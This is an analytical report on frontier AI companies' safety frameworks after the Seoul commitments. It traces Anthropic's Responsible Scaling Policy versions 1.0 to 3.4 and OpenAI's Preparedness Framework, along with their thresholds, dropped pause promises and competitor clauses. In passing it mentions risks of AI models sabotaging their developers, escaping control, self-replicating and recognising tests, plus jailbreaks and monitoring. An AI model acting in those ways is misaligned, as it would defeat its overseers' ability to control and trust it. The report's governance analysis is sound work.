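METR does not count the two partial documents. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not include a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on phones and other products. Leaving IBM out seems right, because the promise was entirely about severe risks. Leaving Samsung out is more debatable if it makes only on-device models, but such models are small and the Seoul text is about the most capable ones.

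The latest check on some of these companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The nonprofit and a panel of experts graded nine developers, seven of which had signed at Seoul, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. The best count for late 2026 is therefore still twelve of twenty companies with a published framework, though the evidence for the other six companies without one is METR's list from December 2025.

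Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office. In Seoul, however, it promised to publish one. Mistral's last place in the Future of Life Institute's index is about the closest any of the eight companies has come to a penalty.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by November 2025, but seventeen Chinese developers had made a domestic pledge by January 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that this pledge included promises to build risk management mechanisms and define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the pledge's wording very similar to the Seoul text.

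The index also lists the published frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. These ratings are weak evidence of what the companies do, because at least Anthropic's comes from its own answer to a survey. Even so, OpenAI's framework was notably still in progress two and a half years after its first version.

### Whether the thresholds were real

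Publishing a policy was the easier part of the commitment. On or soon after the day of the Seoul announcement, Stein-Perlman warned that people might not notice if a company wrote a basically meaningless one. Critics have since argued that many of the companies did roughly this, publishing the required policies without setting thresholds that could ever stop them.

METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, supports part of the charge. It records which frameworks contain each element, and three matter most for paragraph IV: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic lacked only conditions for halting deployment. Of the twenty companies that had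 promised not to develop or deploy a model above its threshold, only six had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A framework's thresholds can also be too vague to use. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

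AI companies have had only a few years to develop what the nuclear industry built up over decades, so low scores against that standard do not prove bad faith. But inexperience explains only part of the shortfall. A company that matched the best commitment any developer has already made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This is its most damaging finding, because under the Seoul text it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also makes the project's count of six fully compliant companies seem generous.

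Defenders of the process can reply that a vague public document is much more useful than none. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company publishes a detailed threshold or hires an outside auditor, its rivals can no longer claim that doing so is impractical. They add that low marks may embarrass a company into improving, and that investors and regulators can see where the gaps are. Publication also creates a record of changes. By November 2026 METR's *Published company policies* held nine versions of Anthropic's policy, and without such records nobody could trace a promise from one version to the next as Zhu did.

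California and the EU both built legal duties around frameworks like these, which would have been harder if few companies had written one. But Gallagher argues that legislators adopted the industry's approach because it was what could pass, and so left the companies to write the substance and to check it.

The reply is a persuasive defence of publishing frameworks, and the deadline deserves some credit for their publication, but the reply does not rebut the charge about thresholds. Stein-Perlman feared that nobody would notice which frameworks were weak. Comparison shows which ones are, but a company with a low score could carry on as before.

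### What happened to the refusal to proceed

Several frameworks also added exceptions that are not in the Seoul text. In the February 2025 version of its framework, published within days of the deadline, Google said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

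The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained all three elements of paragraph IV. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, were not among the nine developers in the institute's index.

Whether the four companies broke their Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the preamble. If the refusal in paragraph IV is a standing promise, a company breaks it by reserving the right to build a model above its threshold because a rival is doing so. If paragraph IV is one of the "approaches" that may evolve, a company only has to announce the change and give its reasons. Anthropic gave reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so on the second reading it complied with the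 Seoul text while abandoning the strongest promise in it. The first reading is closer to what the public was told in May 2024, when the UK government and the press presented the refusal as a firm commitment.

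## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the pause commitment to version 3

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of this kind, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The revisions matter beyond Anthropic because, as Williams and Freund point out, many other companies modelled their own frameworks on the RSP. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building any model that it could not make safe. By early 2026 it had dropped that promise, though some of what replaced it is more detailed than anything in the original policy.

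| Version | Date | Direction | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Safety levels and a duty to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mostly looser | Broader competitor clause, less frequent tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Mixed | More thresholds, but no duty to define the next level early |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Looser | Narrower security standard for insiders |
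| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting | No general duty to pause, new Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Mostly clarification | New wording for the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Tighter | New powers for Anthropic's trust over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Unclear | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Mixed | AI research threshold harder to reach, redactions disclosed |

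### Version 1.0 and the duty to pause

Anthropic (2023) organised version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

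ASL-3 models needed two kinds of safeguards. Before training one, Anthropic had to secure the weights so well that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, expert red-teamers had to try, and fail, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

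Anthropic wrote that its scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the models outgrew the company's safety measures. Two pages later it committed explicitly to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded the company's security. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The White House pledge, which Anthropic had signed two months earlier, contained no comparable commitment.

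Anthropic also explained how it would avoid training a dangerous model by accident. It would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power an equally able model would have needed under older methods). It would set the warning threshold at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model crossed that threshold just after one test, Anthropic would test it again by the time it reached four times the threshold, when it should still be below the dangerous level.

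Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk when judging how much risk its own model added, because a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

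Anthropic could also amend the policy. The company's board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. Anthropic then had to publish the change before putting it into practice.

### Version 2.0: more flexible rules and a broader exception

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the main promise. Its first sentence called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The details changed a great deal, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists most of the revisions.

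Several of the changes loosened the policy. Anthropic now tested models every six months instead of every three, and it dropped the fixed requirement for a sixfold buffer. A model's ability to replicate itself now triggered more testing and faster preparation, but no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards. The company also stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers.

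Other changes improved the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. It also now had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, whereas version 1.0 had cleared any model that did not trigger a fixed test.

The changelog omits the most important loosening. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the emergency exception into a competitor clause in this version. The clause appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes. Under the clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival with weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

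An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments before using it. None of the eleven entries in the changelog for version 2.0 mentions the footnote, although some cover technical matters.

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed its first year and disclosed four lapses, which remain in its online log of updates, Anthropic (2026):

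- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tasks in its test for autonomous abilities without amending the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- It left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, out of some tests.
- It had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

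Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, which is clearly right for the three days. The missing techniques were more serious because their absence could make a dangerous model look safe. Still, Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its lapses, which version 1.0 did not require.

Less reassuringly, Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by relaxing or clarifying the rule. For instance, it doubled the three-month interval between tests, although it had missed the deadline by only three days. The company argued that the old schedule had forced its teams to rush, which may well be true, but a policy cannot restrain a company for long if the company relaxes each rule it finds inconvenient.

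### Versions 2.1 and 2.2, and the switch to ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opened with the same commitment as version 2.0. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme and split the threshold for AI research in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

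In the same revision Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It still had to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training a model that reached it. The old promise would have required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before building its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic moved to ASL-3 about two months after this revision and never defined ASL-4 in any detail.

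Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a footnote about ASL-3 security. Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to guard against. It now excluded every "sophisticated" insider, the employees best placed to steal model weights, and defined them as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

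Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons at this level came from many people misusing an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is a fair reason to rank theft below jailbreaks, but theft by an insider could still do serious harm, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

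Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models in the same month, according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 still placed all the company's models under ASL-2, so Anthropic almost certainly narrowed the standard first and adopted it shortly afterwards. The dates alone do not prove that Anthropic was unable to meet the older wording in time, though that is a natural suspicion.

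The switch is good evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. Anthropic had not established that any model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy then required it to act as though the model had crossed. It built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous content, and it says it developed them to comply with the policy. We have only Anthropic's word for the motive, but the company did what its policy required.

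### What changed in version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. For each danger, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, along with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

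The two columns differ sharply on novel weapons. If a model could help an expert team create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself promises only to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers. It had designed ASL-3 to stop much less capable attackers.

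Version 2.2 had required at least ASL-4 security, the corresponding protection, for models at AI R&D-5, and Anthropic expected to require it for the higher weapons threshold too. The company weakened a firm promise by moving this protection to the recommendations.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards are not ready? | Equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of models at least as capable | No general duty to delay |
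| Must Anthropic protect weights against states? | Yes, at AI R&D-5 | Recommended for the industry |
| What if rivals lack equivalent safeguards? | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not delay unless it has a clear lead |
| What if AI can do an entry-level researcher's work? | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
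| What does Anthropic publish about risk? | Summaries of its reports when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| When do outsiders review the risk assessment? | Anthropic seeks expert input | Required for some heavily redacted reports |

Anthropic also removed the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Two promises to delay remain in an appendix, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

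Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the case Anthropic says it worries about. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, and the company admits it will often lack that information. Under the old footnote, the safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic decided that a rival's conduct justified lowering them. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

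On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 research threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, the company removed AI R&D-4, along with the requirement to make a written case about the risks. The one remaining research threshold was close to the old AI R&D-5 and covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

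Some of this duty reappears in the reporting rules. Anthropic promises that once sabotage by AI systems becomes plausible, it will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall risk. This is weaker than a promise to show that the risk is acceptable, though it may apply to earlier models.

Anthropic also dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons, and cyber operations from the list of dangers. It had listed cyber operations only as a capability to monitor.

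### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic now promised to disclose much more. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the company's bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

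The promise to publish Risk Reports is firmer. In each report, Anthropic must cover every public model and any internal model that adds significant risk, explain how dangerous it thinks they are with safeguards in place, and say why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Williams and Freund note that no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

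Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Trust can decide that a report meets both conditions. When Anthropic launched version 3.0, none of its models required a review.

The terms of a review are quite good. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers must have no close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their criticisms as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

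### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic argued that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce a clear warning that other companies and governments would act on, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

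The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that one developer might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which aims to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The argument from ambiguity is not very convincing. The old policy already required Anthropic to assume, in unclear cases, that the model had crossed the threshold, and that rule worked in May 2025. Ambiguity makes it harder to persuade others to act, but it did not stop Anthropic from following its own policy. The RAND example is also only partly relevant, because the standard Anthropic moved to its recommendations was Security Level 4.

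The argument from competition, which is also the usual argument for a competitor clause, is more serious. Anthropic added that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to remove the pause altogether, since the old footnote already let Anthropic respond to careless rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper explained the if-then method and recommended an escape clause, led the work on version 3.0. He defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and expected some readers to resent the move away from "hard commitments". He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression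 that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

### How conditional was the old promise?

Williams and Freund report two partly conflicting complaints from critics, and each is right about a different period. Some critics say that Anthropic made its commitment look more binding than it was, while others say that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

Karnofsky's "always" is hard to reconcile with version 1.0. Its emergency clause covered a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, which would not normally include a commercial rival with poor safeguards. Anthropic had also written that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own. Anthropic could amend the policy, as any developer can with a voluntary framework, but the promise of September 2023 was otherwise close to unconditional.

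Karnofsky is right that from October 2024 the promise depended on competitors. But Anthropic put the condition in a footnote, left it out of the changelog, and began the document with a commitment that mentioned no exception. Even Anthropic seems to have overlooked the condition later, because its introduction to version 3.0 describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It would be understandable if members of the public misread the promise in the same way.

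In February 2026, Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy, rather than the footnote, before the old promise could become hard to keep. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic did not break the RSP by releasing a model that the policy forbade, but it withdrew a promise that many people had reasonably relied on, and the critics are right to trust its next promises less.

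Williams and Freund were less critical. They initially reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have been a dramatic warning to governments, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They became more positive after studying the new text, and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep.

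That conclusion is sensible if Anthropic was never going to pause, which Williams and Freund already thought unlikely. But it is a weak defence of the company's earlier conduct, because it implies that the RSP's central promise was largely empty. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They add that, by its own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

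### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gave two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress was double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation.

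Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. Suppose better methods and more computing power normally increase effective compute ninefold each year. AI would then have to help deliver two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

The company also clarified that it remained free to pause in cases the policy did not cover. This adds little, since any company is free to pause. In slightly stronger wording, Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer.

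Version 3.2 tightened the policy. The Trust can now request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Previously, a review was compulsory only in the narrow case described above, and the Trust was only consulted on the choice of reviewers. The reviews that the Trust requests do not have to be made public, however.

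In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel weapons. A model now has to be able to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Previously it only had to give an expert-backed team significant help. But the weapons now need only be about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas before they had to be far worse. Some models that met the old threshold may not meet the new one, and vice versa.

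Anthropic made the research threshold harder to reach in version 3.4. Progress must now be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly, as well as twice what Anthropic would expect without AI. So if AI did most of the research but only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, and it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but the compulsory reviews and the promises to delay both depend on the threshold, so the change also postpones them.

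Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, at least in general terms. But it reduces the number of employees who must be shown the full report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. This slightly weakens an internal check, because fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

Version 3.4 is probably still in force, because METR's archive held nine versions of the policy in November 2026, as many as the table above lists.

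### What Anthropic did in 2026

The company has kept up the new reporting so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and has a section on the limits of its own analysis, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met its goal for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bug bounties for biological weapons. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, but the goal had a deadline and a fairly clear test.

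In April 2026, less than two months after version 3.0, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This was the company's most cautious decision of the spring, but it had little to do with the RSP. The research group Epoch AI later found, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

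Anthropic had just removed cyber operations from the RSP, so no threshold in the policy could have required the restriction. Anthropic imposed the restriction anyway, which counts against the view that the company became reckless after dropping its pause commitment. The lack of a threshold also meant that Anthropic alone decided how long the restriction should last. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

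In the autumn Anthropic added a goal to its Roadmap, a policy framework on how fast AI research should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November it activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. That part was probably the threshold for automated research, since critics responded by attacking the race towards AI that can build itself.

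At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was close to what the company had promised in 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed legislation to limit the speed of AI development, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation.

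The pause is narrower than the one in version 1.0, which covered training as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time; until then, Anthropic can resume releases whenever it likes.

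## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its use in 2026

OpenAI has revised its framework much less often than Anthropic has revised its own. OpenAI published a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 was still in use in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI concluded that one of its models had reached the framework's highest danger level. OpenAI slowed its work on the model, then released it about a month after first warning about the danger.

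### The December 2023 beta

OpenAI (2023) described its plan for a framework that October, in a report on its progress with the commitments it had made in July. The beta followed on 18 December. It covered four categories of risk, which Dawn (2023) explained in plain terms:

- Cybersecurity, a model's ability to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.
- Weapons, its tendency to help someone create a dangerous chemical, organism or nuclear weapon.
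- Persuasion, its power to influence how people behave.
- Autonomy, in particular whether it could escape its programmers' control.

OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), it would do this both before and after adding mitigations (protective measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests). OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigations, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below after mitigations.

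If a model scored "high" before mitigations, for example because it was very useful to hackers, OpenAI could keep training it but could not release it until mitigations had brought the score down to "medium". If a model still scored "critical" after mitigations, OpenAI had to stop developing it. This pause commitment had no exception for competition. OpenAI also planned to repeat its tests at least every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

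The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the framework existed and thought it better than expected, but found it vague in several places and its "critical" thresholds too high. The blogger also warned that the framework would work only if OpenAI followed its spirit and did not game the measurements.

### The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made one of its most measurable safety promises outside the framework. On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before signing the White House pledge, it set up a team for "superalignment", research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over the next four years.

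The promise was hard to check, even though it included a number, because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had. OpenAI also did not specify how much the researchers would get each year, so it could have given them almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on schedule.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

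It is fair to treat OpenAI's pledge to devote a fifth of its 2023 computing power to alignment research as abandoned, because the company has apparently never published an account of how much it used. However, the pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027, and OpenAI still does alignment research. It could probably meet the pledge easily now, because it was a much smaller company in 2023.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. This is unrelated to the similar figure in the 2023 pledge, which was for research.

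### What changed in April 2025

| Question | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks have thresholds? | Cyberattack, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Which levels? | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| When may OpenAI release a model? | Risk after mitigations is "medium" or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
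| When must development stop? | Risk after mitigations is "critical" | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| What if a rival is careless? | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it could make existing ways of causing such harm significantly more dangerous, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create new ways of causing such harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

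OpenAI may now release High models, whereas the old limit was "medium", but most of this apparent loosening comes from a change in what the rating measures. The old limit applied to the score after mitigations, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards worked well enough. Version 2 rates the abilities alone and assesses the safeguards separately.

More importantly, the framework no longer sets a fixed standard for acceptable risk. The beta required OpenAI to reduce the remaining risk to a level it had defined in advance. Now the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational role, but the beta's release rule had depended on "medium".

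OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Both points are reasonable. But under the beta, OpenAI could not have released a model that still rated "high" on persuasion after safeguards. Nothing in the new arrangement would clearly prevent such a release, so OpenAI dropped the commitment rather than moving it to another document.

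Other dangers became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It also split autonomy into separate abilities. The ability to speed up AI research kept its thresholds, but the abilities to survive and replicate, and to act for long periods without human direction, became research categories. OpenAI would set thresholds for self-replication only after a model could already replicate itself well enough to cause severe harm.

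OpenAI now tests models mainly before deployment. It tests a checkpoint during development only if it forecasts that the model may already be dangerous by then.

Parts of version 2 are stronger. Once a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before using it internally on a large scale. The Seoul commitments did not cover internal use. OpenAI must also compile a Safeguards Report for High models, which should cover the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

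These additions are useful, but OpenAI also dropped one category, demoted parts of two others and replaced a defined limit with its own judgement. Version 2 is therefore closer to a gradual loosening of commitments than to a steady tightening.

### The clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added a competitor clause, which applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust" its own safeguards in the same area of risk, but only if:

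1. it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
2. it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. it publicly acknowledges the change;
4. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI was more open about its clause than Anthropic had been. The clause has its own section in the framework, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, explains it. The clause's conditions are also stricter than Anthropic's were, particularly the requirement that OpenAI remain safer than the rival.

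The conditions still leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. If a dangerous model is already widely available, another may add little to the overall risk, so the second condition is easiest to meet in the situation that triggers the clause. It is also easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none.

OpenAI's advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models as one factor when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to this step, so the advisers could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without invoking the clause or announcing anything.

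OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause itself by the end of 2026. It would have had to announce the change, and it defended its most controversial release of that year by pointing to its own safeguards.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues object to leadership's power to override the group.

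The leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group is a weakness, although there is no public sign that the leadership used it in 2026. Outsiders might not find out if it did. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment but makes no clear promise to publish the group's recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation, which gives them a chance to object.

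Critics also complain that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that a model is safe enough to release. It defines severe harm in numbers but sets no numerical limit on how likely that harm may be when it releases a model. The advisers must be "confident" in the safeguards, which could mean 80 percent sure or 99.9 percent sure. OpenAI does set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work, but only as it prepares a deployment.

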